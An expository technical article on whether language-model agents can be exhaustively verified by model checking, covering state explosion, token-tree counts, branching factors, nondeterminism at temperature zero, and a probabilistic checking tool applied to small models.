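# How many ways a language-model agent can behave, and whether they can be checked exhaustively

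## Exhaustive checking and how an agent run unfolds

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that continues text. The model writes in tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are often words or parts of words. The surrounding program scans the output for tool calls, each of which gives a tool's name and arguments in a format the program can parse. It executes each call it finds, which lets the agent search a database, edit a file or send a payment. An observation is anything that comes back, such as a tool result, a web page or a user's reply. The program adds the observation to the text, and the model continues from there. A trajectory is the full record of one run: the generated text, tool calls and their results, in order.

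An agent may produce different trajectories from the same request, and in one of the possible trajectories it may do something its owner wanted to rule out. Running the agent a few hundred times will show what it usually does, but it is harder to show that it never does something it shouldn't. Designers of computer chips and communication protocols use model checking for this. A program explores all reachable states of a formal model to decide whether a property holds. Whether this is feasible depends on the number of states, and a language-model agent has a great many.

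### Model checking

A state is a snapshot of everything that can affect what the system does next. A transition leads from one state to another that can follow it. Labels mark the facts of interest in each state, such as "the door is open", and the property is a statement about the labels along every path through the model. Engineers usually write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A typical property is that no path leads to a state labeled "unsafe".

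To check this, the program starts from the initial state, collects the states that can follow it, then the states that can follow those, and skips any it has already visited. If it reaches an unsafe state, the path to that state is a counterexample that an engineer can replay step by step. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for every run of the model, however long, because a run can only move among states the program has visited.

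Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, checked a "consequence engine", a component that simulates each action open to a robot and discards those with worse outcomes for people. Their model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can move to any square in one step, while each of two humans has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target, but could not prove that no human ever falls in, because in several situations the hole lies between the robot and the person it needs to reach. The researchers then proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, it never afterwards believes that this human has fallen into the hole.

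All of this holds for the grid. The original experiment used small physical robots, two of them standing in for humans. Dennis and colleagues replaced the floor with 25 squares because the method needs a finite set of states. The physical robot had saved at least one of the two "humans" in about 58% of runs. The grid gave very different figures, mainly because it was much cruder than the floor. Model checking proves properties of the model, so someone still has to argue that the model resembles the real system.

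### Whether, how likely, and how likely at worst

The check on the hole used a plain transition system, in which the arrows show only what can follow what. That is enough to settle whether something can happen. Dennis and colleagues also exported their model to PRISM, a checker that handles probabilities, and got a finer answer: the first human never falls in, and the second does so with probability 0.71875. (This is exactly 23/32, the sort of fraction that a few tosses of a fair coin produce.)

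With probabilities on its arrows the model is a Markov chain: a set of states with fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. The probability x(s) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s then follows from a system of linear equations, one for each state:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of x is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in states with no path to an unsafe state.

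Some of the probabilities are often unknown, such as how likely a customer is to change her mind. A Markov decision process (MDP) extends a Markov chain by adding choices without assigning them probabilities. The checker then looks for the choices that make the unsafe outcome most or least likely, by taking the maximum or minimum in the equation over the choices available at each state.

For example, suppose each attempt by a payment program succeeds with probability 0.7, charges the customer twice with probability 0.1, and times out with probability 0.2, after which the program tries again. The plain transition system shows only that a double charge is possible. In the Markov chain, the probability x of a double charge satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so x = 0.125. If an operator instead chooses after each time-out whether to retry or cancel, and nobody can predict her choice, the MDP gives a range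 for this probability, from 0.1 if she always cancels to 0.125 if she always retries.

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to language-model agents, once an abstraction has mapped the agent's detailed states to a finite set. It uses a Markov chain when the environment is fully probabilistic and an MDP when the behaviour of tools is partly unknown. In one example, an engineer might want to bound the probability that a flight-booking agent books without the user's confirmation.

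### State explosion

In each of these models, the number of states can grow too quickly for exhaustive checking. A system with n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ possible states. Ten variables give 1,024 states, twenty give about a million, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A checker that visited a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to cover the hundred-variable system. This growth is called state explosion. Combining components also causes it, since two components with a thousand states each have a million joint states. Memory does too, since a system that remembers its last ten inputs has a separate state for every possible sequence of ten.

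The consequence engine gives a rough idea of when exhaustive checking becomes impractical. Dennis and colleagues also tested it apart from the grid, with four abstract actions that could each have any, all or none of four bad outcomes. The checker covered all 65,536 combinations of those sixteen yes/no facts. Ten actions with the same four outcomes would make 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Real systems seldom reach every combination, and engineers can merge detailed states into coarser ones, but the number of combinations before any such reduction doubles with each added yes/no fact.

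### Agents that choose from a list of plans

People were checking autonomous agents' decisions in this way well before language models began making them. A group around Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher at the University of Liverpool wanted evidence that would help a regulator certify unmanned aircraft. Their agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent holds explicit beliefs about the world and explicit goals, and a programmer supplies the plans it acts on. A plan has a trigger, a guard (a condition that must be true before the plan applies) and a list of steps.

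*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype agent that turns to an outside planner when its ordinary plans have run out. The planner returns new plans, each with a list of the ethical concerns it risks violating, and the agent compares them by a fixed ranking. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of the airport staff, or carry straight on into a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway. From least to most serious, the ranking is damage to the unmanned aircraft itself, damage to airport hardware, a collision with people, and a collision with a manned aircraft, so the agent turns left.

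For the verification, Dennis and colleagues used another scenario, in which an intruder aircraft approaches head-on and may appear or disappear at any point. The checker went through every order in which the agent might try its three emergency plans, with each plan either succeeding or failing. It established that whenever the agent picks a plan that violates some concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as grave. Checking each property took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer, and the checker explored 54 model states. Dennis and colleagues left open how the approach would scale. They also wrote the planner's answers into the code for each scenario instead of building a general planner.

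The journal article that grew out of this work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), shows that the agent chooses "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". An agent with a faulty sensor may therefore steer into a person and still satisfy the proof, because it believed the way was clear. The proof also compares only the plans on the list, so it does not rule out a better plan that nobody supplied. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) adds another condition, that the system's reasoning in normal circumstances is ethical by default, backed up by testing or separate verification. The system falls back on planning or learning only in exceptional circumstances, and the paper describes these techniques as inherently hard to verify.

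The approach remains in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) is among the works that favour BDI agents because a checker, Agent Java PathFinder, can check the same program code the agent will run in operation. The checking is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent.

### When a language model makes the choice

A checker can check a program directly, without a separate model, only if it can determine all of the program's executions. This is possible for a BDI agent because its plans are in the source code, its guards are conditions that a person can read, and most of the branching comes from the environment, where the checker can try each case in turn.

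A language model is poorly suited to exhaustive checking. It expresses each choice as a string of tokens, and the number of possible strings is enormous even for short texts. Its preference for one tool over another depends on a very large number of numerical weights rather than an explicit rule. Any change in the preceding text can shift that preference, so the whole text is part of the state. In ordinary use, the model also samples its output at random, so the same state can lead to different actions.

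In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the task as determining whether a plan π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions, satisfies a safety property φ. In their view, this is hard because the agent generates π stochastically and π may be open-ended. A single finished plan is often easy to check, since a program can read through the actions and look for a breach. But a guarantee about the agent must also cover every other plan it might have written.

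### The agent loop

To see where those other plans come from, one has to follow a run round by round. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the state of an agent at round r as

Sᵣ = (G, Cᵣ, Mᵣ, Toolsᵣ, Eᵣ)

where G is the user's goal, Cᵣ the conversation so far, Mᵣ memory and retrieved documents, Toolsᵣ the tools on offer, and Eᵣ the environment, including files, databases, the clock and other people. The model sees only the part of this that the program writes into its context, the input text for that call. One round then has four steps:

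1. The model generates a text: Yᵣ ~ D(P(· | Sᵣ)). P is the model's probability distribution over next tokens, and D is the decoder, the procedure that picks tokens from it one after another.
2. The program turns the text into an action: Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ).
3. The environment returns an observation: Oᵣ = ℰ(Aᵣ; Eᵣ), which depends on the action and on the condition of the environment at that moment.
4. The program computes the next state: Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ).

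The deliberate randomness is in the first step. In a toy example by Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent has four candidates for its next token: looking up the order (probability 0.637), escalating the case (0.202), asking for clarification (0.142) and denying the request (0.019). (In real models, each of these names would take several tokens.) A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder does something else in more than a third of runs. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different draw can change the rest of the text, then the tool call, then the observation and the state that starts the next round.

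Sorting the steps by what settles their outcome gives a first sketch of a formal model:

| Step | What settles the outcome | Counterpart in a formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the text Yᵣ | A random draw from the model's probabilities | A transition with probabilities |
| Parsing it into the action Aᵣ | Fixed code | A transition with one outcome |
| Receiving the observation Oᵣ | Outsiders: users, websites, databases, other services | An open choice, or probabilities where someone knows them |
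| Updating the state to Sᵣ₊₁ | Fixed code | A transition with one outcome |

On this reading, an agent at work in the world is a Markov decision process (MDP), and it becomes a Markov chain only if someone can assign probabilities to the outsiders' actions.

This sorting is slightly too simple, because the random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting value, the seed. With the same seed, weights, context and numerical conditions, the model writes the same text again. This helps an engineer replay an incident, but it doesn't help with exhaustive checking, because a fixed seed produces only one of the possible runs and leaves the rest unexamined.

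Greedy decoding doesn't make a deployed agent fully predictable either. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly alter the computed scores. Hydari and Iqbal note that when two tokens are nearly tied, such a small change can flip the choice, and the text diverges from there. The "fixed code" can also run differently each time, since a parser that retries after a time-out takes a different path when one occurs. Outside the agent, web pages and database rows can change whatever the seed.

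### A refund agent

An online shop's refund agent is a small enough example to illustrate all of these complications. It resembles the support agent in Hydari and Iqbal and has four tools: look up an order, check eligibility, issue a refund, and escalate to a human. Its one rule is that it must not issue a refund before an eligibility check has succeeded.

Two labels are enough to state the rule formally. Let *refund* hold at the moment when the agent issues a refund, and let *ok* hold once an eligibility check has returned a positive answer. In temporal logic the rule is

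¬*refund* W *ok*

where ¬ means "not" and W, the "weak until" operator, means that the left-hand side must remain true until the right-hand side becomes true, or for ever if it never does. Dantas and colleagues give a rule of the same type, that authentication must precede data access. Writing such a rule by hand is a sensible precaution: on one benchmark in their survey, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

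An agent obeys the rule if it looks up the order, checks eligibility, receives a yes and issues the refund, or if it escalates at once and never refunds anything. It breaks the rule if it looks up the order and issues the refund without checking eligibility, or if it checks, receives a no and issues the refund anyway. In both of these cases, the agent has broken the rule as soon as it issues the refund, and nothing it does later can change that.

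## How many texts a model can produce, and how many it is likely to produce

Every run of the refund agent starts with the model writing text, so counting the possible runs requires first counting the possible texts.

### Counting texts

At each step the model can add any of the K tokens in its vocabulary. That gives K texts of one token. Each of these has K continuations, so there are K² texts of two tokens, and Kᴸ texts of L tokens. Hydari and Iqbal work this out for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 20 tokens, about one ordinary sentence:

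50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

A checker that visits a billion states a second would take 2.5 seconds to check all the two-token texts, about 35 hours for the three-token texts, about 200 years for the four-token texts, and about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years for the 20-token texts.

Most of these texts are gibberish, and some spell the same words, since many words divide into tokens in more than one way. But even if only one token in a hundred made sense at each step, 500 options would remain, and there would still be 500²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁵³, possible 20-token texts.

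### Finite, infinite, or too many to list

The number of possible texts is finite if their length is limited. Without a limit, it is infinite, because the model can always add another token.

A model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed window is equivalent to a Markov chain with finitely many states, even if it generates text forever. Each state is the text currently in the window. Each new token makes that text one token longer until the window is full, and after that each new token replaces the oldest one. The model computes its probabilities only from the text in the window, so they depend only on the current state, as the definition of a Markov chain requires.

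With a window of N tokens, the states are all the texts of 1 to N tokens, and their number is

K + K² + … + Kᴺ = K(Kᴺ − 1)/(K − 1)

For a tiny model, one can write down the whole chain. Zekri and colleagues trained one on a string of zeros and ones, with a window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Feeding it all 14 texts gave them the complete table of transition probabilities. A model checker could handle that table in an instant. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries in the table at about 10⁹⁶³². Each state has one such entry for every token in the vocabulary of about 50,000, so there are roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ states. Current models have much longer windows. With the same vocabulary and a window of a million tokens, the number of states would have 4.7 million digits.

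So there are infinitely many possible texts if their length is unlimited, but the model has only finitely many states. The methods of model checking therefore apply in principle, whereas a search through infinitely many states might never end. The probability of reaching an unsafe state still follows from a system of linear equations, one per state. There are far too many states to list or visit one by one, but this doesn't rule out methods that deal with many states together, for instance by proving something about every text that contains a certain tool call.

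The result also applies only to the model. An agent's state includes its environment too, so the agent has finitely many states only if the environment does.

### Why the tree of texts does not merge

A model checker saves a great deal of work by skipping states it has already visited. On the robot's grid in Dennis and colleagues, twenty moves allow 25²⁰ routes, or about 9 × 10²⁷, but the robot is always on one of 25 squares, so the checker doesn't have to follow every route.

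This doesn't work for text. Each new state is the old text plus one token, so it can only have come from the state without that last token. The states therefore form a tree in which no two routes lead to the same state, and there are as many states as routes.

For example, the refund agent might write "Let me look up that order" or "I'll look up that order" and then make the same tool call. A person would consider these the same situation, but they give the model different contexts, and the probability that it later skips the eligibility check may differ between them. An engineer can treat them as one state, but she has to justify this approximation.

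In the chain that Zekri and colleagues describe, states begin to merge once the window is full. Each new token then pushes out the oldest one, so two texts that differ only in their oldest token lead to the same state if the same token follows. By then the tree already has Kᴺ branches, so the merging comes too late to help a checker.

### From scores to a sampled token

The count so far treats all tokens alike, but the model strongly prefers some of them. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

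pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the operator can usually set. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

Many operators also truncate the distribution before drawing a token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the others to zero and rescales those of the kept tokens to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. It keeps only a few tokens when one is much more probable than the others, and many when the probability is spread widely.

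In the toy support agent of Hydari and Iqbal, the logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. The settings have the following effects:

| Setting | Look up | Escalate | Clarify | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| T = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| T = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
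| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.760 | 0.240 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hydari and Iqbal give the values for the three temperatures, and the remaining rows follow from the same logits. Changing the temperature alone never reduces a probability to zero, but it can change which tokens top-p removes. At T = 0.5, the two most probable actions have a combined probability of 0.956, so top-p with p = 0.9 would also remove the request for clarification, which it keeps at T = 1.

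### Possible texts and probable texts

The exponential of any number is greater than zero, so without truncation every token has a positive probability at every step. Every text does too, since its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zekri and colleagues use this in their proofs to show that the chain can get from any full window to any other within N steps.

The refund agent can therefore issue a refund without checking eligibility, unless the surrounding program blocks the call. The same is true of any other forbidden action that its tools would carry out. A checker that looks only at which outputs are possible, and not at how likely they are, would find a counterexample for a well-trained model as easily as for a badly trained one, so its result wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

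The counterexample may also be absurdly improbable. If it needs 20 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹²⁰, and nobody will ever see it. With untruncated sampling, the useful question is how likely the agent is to break the rule, and answering it takes a model with probabilities. (On a real computer, rounding can turn a very small probability into exactly zero, so a few texts may in fact be out of reach. This is an accident of the arithmetic and a poor basis for a safety argument.)

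Truncation reduces the set of texts the agent can write, so the agent may no longer be able to break the rule. With k = 50, at most 50²⁰ texts of 20 tokens remain, or about 9.5 × 10³³. One can easily check whether a particular text remains by running the model over it and seeing whether each token is among the 50 most likely at its position. Checking whether any forbidden text remains requires searching the truncated tree, which is a task for a model checker.

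Such a search covers only the settings it was run with. If the operator later raises p from 0.9 to 0.95, the agent can write texts that the search didn't cover. Which tokens are cut also depends on the context, so a token that ranks 51st after one wording may rank third after another. Even if top-k removed a tool call in every case an engineer looked at, she can't conclude that the agent is unable to make that call.

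### The branching factor

Even a truncated tree exaggerates how much choice the model really has, because one or two of the remaining tokens often have most of the probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the effective amount of choice with a branching factor, which they compute from the entropy of the model's output. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty:

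H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A choice among n equally likely options has entropy H = log n, so exp(H) = n. For an uneven choice, exp(H) is the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. The toy support agent has four possible actions at any positive temperature, but its effective number of options is about 2.6 at T = 1 and 1.6 at T = 0.5.

For a whole output of L tokens after a prompt x, the branching factor is

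B = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_L | x) / L)

H is now the entropy over all texts of length L, and H/L is the average entropy per token. The effective number of texts is then Bᴸ. One can picture B as the number of branches at each fork of a regular tree with Bᴸ leaves.

Nobody can compute H exactly for a long output, because the sum runs over all possible texts. Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. For short outputs, they calculated the entropy of the model's distribution at each step. For long ones, they used only the probabilities of the tokens the model picked, which takes much less computation and gives nearly the same average over a long text.

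Their main experiments compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with aligned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They used Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, at T = 1 and p = 0.9. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, writing without certain banned words, writing news articles and stories, and continuing strings of random tokens.

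Alignment training typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller. The reduction was largest at the beginning of the output, where the branching factor could fall from about 12 to 1.2. In one openly released series of models, tested on story writing, it fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training on example answers, and then to 2.17 after training on human preferences.

The branching factor also depends on the temperature. At T = 0.6, all six models tested on science and mathematics questions had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 had a branching factor of 1.31 in its base version and 1.28 in its aligned version, so a base model can come close to an aligned one when the temperature is low and the task has a definite answer.

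In most cases the branching factor also fell as the output grew longer. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of the output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model generated more text. This happened with both base and aligned models, so the decline seems to come mainly from the growing amount of the model's own text in its context. Alignment sets the starting level and makes the early decline steeper.

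An agent regularly reads text it didn't write, so this decline may not carry over to a long run. Yang and colleagues tested a single agent step, giving the model a task, a partial plan and a message from the environment. The branching factor of the next step was higher when the message reported an event that upset the plan than when everything was going as expected. Random noise had a similar effect. The rise was smaller for heavily aligned models. A single step is limited evidence, but it suggests that an agent's branching factor rises again whenever a tool returns something surprising.

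Yang and colleagues advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds, because fifty samples miss many rare continuations and the estimates rose as the sample grew. The values also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes comparisons between model families unreliable. The models in the main experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may well differ.

### Why a small branching factor still isn't small enough

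A branching factor of 1.2 sounds like hardly any choice, and over a single sentence it isn't much. Over a longer text it adds up:

| Length in tokens | All texts, K = 50,000 | Most texts left by top-k, k = 50 | Effective texts, B = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 × 10⁹³ | 9.5 × 10³³ | 38 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁶⁹ | 83 million |
| 1,000 | 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 10¹⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁷⁹ |

The last column is calculated by assuming that the average branching factor stays at 1.2 over the whole length. A lower average would reduce the numbers enormously, but only a very low one would make a practical difference. At 1.05, a 1,000-token output would still have about 10²¹ effective texts. To keep the number below a billion, the branching factor would have to be under about 1.021.

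The effective number of texts is also a poor guide to how many texts a checker needs to check. If a model writes one standard answer half of the time and otherwise picks at random from a trillion equally likely texts, its effective number of texts is two million. But a checker needs only one text to cover half of the probability, and nearly a trillion to cover 99%. Neither count can be worked out from an average, and the unusual texts may be the ones that matter for a safety property.

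Many of the texts will also differ only in wording. The branching factor does not measure differences in meaning, so two wordings of the same refund confirmation count as different outputs. Much of the growth in the last column may therefore not affect what the agent does.

### Temperature zero

An operator who wants to avoid this growth can set the temperature to zero. The softmax formula would then divide by zero, so programs usually switch to greedy decoding, which in principle leaves a single path through the tree for each prompt.

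In practice, a model can produce several different texts from the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

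The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The server may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. If exactly the same requests came in together again, the server would compute the same result.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. The rewritten routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same work took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%, for a version built into the serving program SGLang.

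*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares a small Qwen model's top choice at 32,640 steps when it ran on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The choice differed at 62 steps, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart, while only 4.3% of all steps had such a small gap. Repeating the run without batching changed nothing.

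The number format made a large difference. On another type of run, the same model's choice changed at 320 of 32,640 steps with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits, and at 45 steps with float16, which keeps more. It never changed with 32-bit numbers, which need about twice the memory and computation. The bfloat16 rate is just under 1% per step, but if the changes were independent, half of all outputs would have diverged after about 70 tokens.

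The number format can also change which text greedy decoding produces. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on the same prompts in bfloat16 and float16 on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change greedy outputs, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can alter the whole chain of reasoning. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues saw accuracy on the same tests vary by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs.

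An engineer can easily miss the problem in testing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose greedy output was the same alone, in a batch of 32 and in two different batches of 128, but differed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on one model at a text length of 512 tokens, at any batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens, batches of eight changed the gap between the two highest logits at more than half of the steps.

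They also tried to prevent these differences by penalising small gaps between the two highest logits during training. On a set of mathematics problems, the share of outputs that differed between single and batched runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining differences occurred at gaps of the same size as before, so the training does not guarantee that single and batched outputs will match.

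For exhaustive checking, the possible outputs of a greedy model on an ordinary server therefore form a tree that branches only at near-ties. If 4.3% of steps are near-ties, a 1,000-token output has about 43 of them. A checker that had to allow for every possible server load would follow both tokens at each one, giving up to 2⁴³ texts, or about 9 trillion. This is a rough upper limit, since most near-ties in the experiment did not change. It is far smaller than 10⁷⁹, but far larger than the single text one might expect at temperature zero.

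### Fixing the decoder leaves the inputs open

Batch-invariant routines make greedy decoding repeatable, and SGLang extends this to sampling by letting the operator set a seed for each request. The model then produces exactly one text for each input.

This moves the counting problem from the output to the input. A customer of the refund agent can write anything, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token messages, as many as there are 20-token outputs. Top-k and top-p don't reduce this number, because they restrict only the model's output. The branching factor doesn't count inputs, since it describes the output after a given prompt. Tool results also enter the context as text, so the same problem applies to them.

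Testing a fully repeatable refund agent on 1,000 messages shows exactly what it will do if it receives one of those messages again under the same conditions, but not what it will do if a customer rephrases one.

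## Checking a truncated tree of tokens

A checker can search the tree of texts for one fixed input once most of its branches have been cut off. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this with a tool called LLMCHECKER in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is a temporal logic for stating how likely a system is to reach a certain kind of state.

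### How LLMCHECKER works

The user supplies a start text, a length L, two limits called α and k, and a measure that gives every text an integer score. For example, the score might be positive if the text leans towards male terms and negative if it leans towards female ones. The tool then goes through these steps:

1. It runs the language model on the start text and ranks the possible next tokens by probability.
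2. It keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, or until it has kept k of them.
3. It adds each kept token to the text, which creates a new state, and labels the transition with the model's own probability. All the remaining probability goes to an end state, where the run stops.
4. It scores each new text and repeats the procedure on it, until the texts are L tokens longer than the start text.
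5. It passes the resulting Markov chain to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, with a question such as "how likely is the process to reach a text with a score above zero?"

If α is 0.8 and the three most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15, the tool keeps all three and assigns the remaining probability of 0.15 to the end state.

Gross and colleagues expected the trees to stay small because models usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens. On 153 prompts from a public collection, the three most probable tokens of Google's Gemma models together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. Llama 2 needed more tokens to reach the same share.

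### The experiments

They tested six models at temperature 1: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Genstruct-7B and BERT. All are small by current standards, with at most about seven billion parameters, and they date from 2018 to 2024. The four start texts were "The player won because", "The exam was", "Our story" and "Lolita, light of my life,". The measures were gendered terms for the first, sentiment for the second, readability for the third and similarity to the text of the novel for the fourth. Some of the results are as follows:

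| Question | Model | α | k | Tokens | States | Encoding time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player: male terms | Gemma-2B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 16,913 | 2,662 s | 0.0020 |
| Player: male terms | Llama-2-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 188,108 | 19,128 s | 0.0003 |
| Player: male terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 255,085 | 23,023 s | 0.0365 |
| Player: female terms | Mistral-7B | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 260,351 | 23,023 s | 0.0030 |
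| Lolita: near copy | Gemma-2B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,843 | 92 s | 0.06 |
| Lolita: near copy | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1,823 | 138 s | 0.33 |
| Exam: positive sentiment | Gemma-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 185 | 11 s | 0.10 |
| Exam: positive sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 690 | 119 s | 0.01 |
| Story: always readable | Gemma-2B | 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 3,906 | 59 s | 0.0158 |

For five tokens after a single start text, encoding Mistral-7B took nearly six and a half hours, and Storm then took about seven hours to answer each question. The numbers of states and transitions imply that the tool expanded about 20,000 texts and kept about 12 next tokens for each, so every further token would make the tree about 12 times larger. At the same speed, encoding six tokens would take about three days, and encoding ten would take about 180 years.

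Gemma-7B and BERT both had a probability of 0.0000 for male terms and for female terms. Gross and colleagues note that neither model produced useful output for that start text, so the zeros don't mean that the models are free of bias. BERT's tree had only 11 states, which form a single path of five tokens with an end state branching off at each step.

### Lower and upper bounds

Every path that LLMCHECKER keeps is a text the model can really produce, with its true probability. The model therefore reaches a bad text at least as often as the tree does. It may do so more often, because the discarded branches can also lead to bad texts. In the worst case all of them do, so

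P_tree(bad) ≤ P_model(bad) ≤ P_tree(bad) + P_tree(end)

where P_tree(end) is the discarded mass, the total probability of reaching an end state.

The limit α gives a rough idea of how large the discarded mass can be. If the k limit never takes effect, the tool keeps at least a fraction α of the probability at each step, and so at least αᴸ after L steps. For α = 0.8 and five tokens, this is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so up to two thirds of the probability may be unexamined. Under the same assumption about k, the probability that Mistral-7B uses male terms is between 0.0365 and 0.71, and the probability that it uses female terms is between 0.003 and 0.675. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model has a male bias, which may well be right, but these overlapping bounds alone don't establish it.

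The same problem affects the comparison of the two Gemma models on *Lolita*. The tool keeps at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of the probability mass, again assuming the k limit never takes effect. The bounds are 0.06 to 0.47 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 to 0.74 for Gemma-7B. Because these ranges overlap, the larger model is not necessarily more likely to copy. These are worst-case bounds, and the actual discarded mass may be much smaller. Storm could compute it from the probability of reaching an end state in the finished chain, which would narrow the bounds without running the language model again.

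### How the k limit can make this worse

The tool keeps a fraction α of the probability only at steps where it reaches α within k tokens. When the model spreads its probability widely, the 15 most probable tokens may hold only half of it. If that happens at all five steps, the tree keeps 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the total probability, even though α is 0.8. The tool therefore discards the most probability at the steps where the model has the most plausible next tokens.

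This probably happened often with Mistral-7B, because an average of 12 kept tokens is close to the maximum of 15. Gross and colleagues also compared different limits directly, using Gemma-2B and the question about male terms:

| α | k | States | Encoding time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32,000 | 9,637 | 637 s | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 499 | 29 s | 0.004 |
| 1.0 | 9 | 911 | 35 s | 0.004 |

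All three trees are listed as two tokens deep, but 911 states is exactly the size of a complete tree three tokens deep with nine branches at each fork, which has 820 texts and 91 end states.

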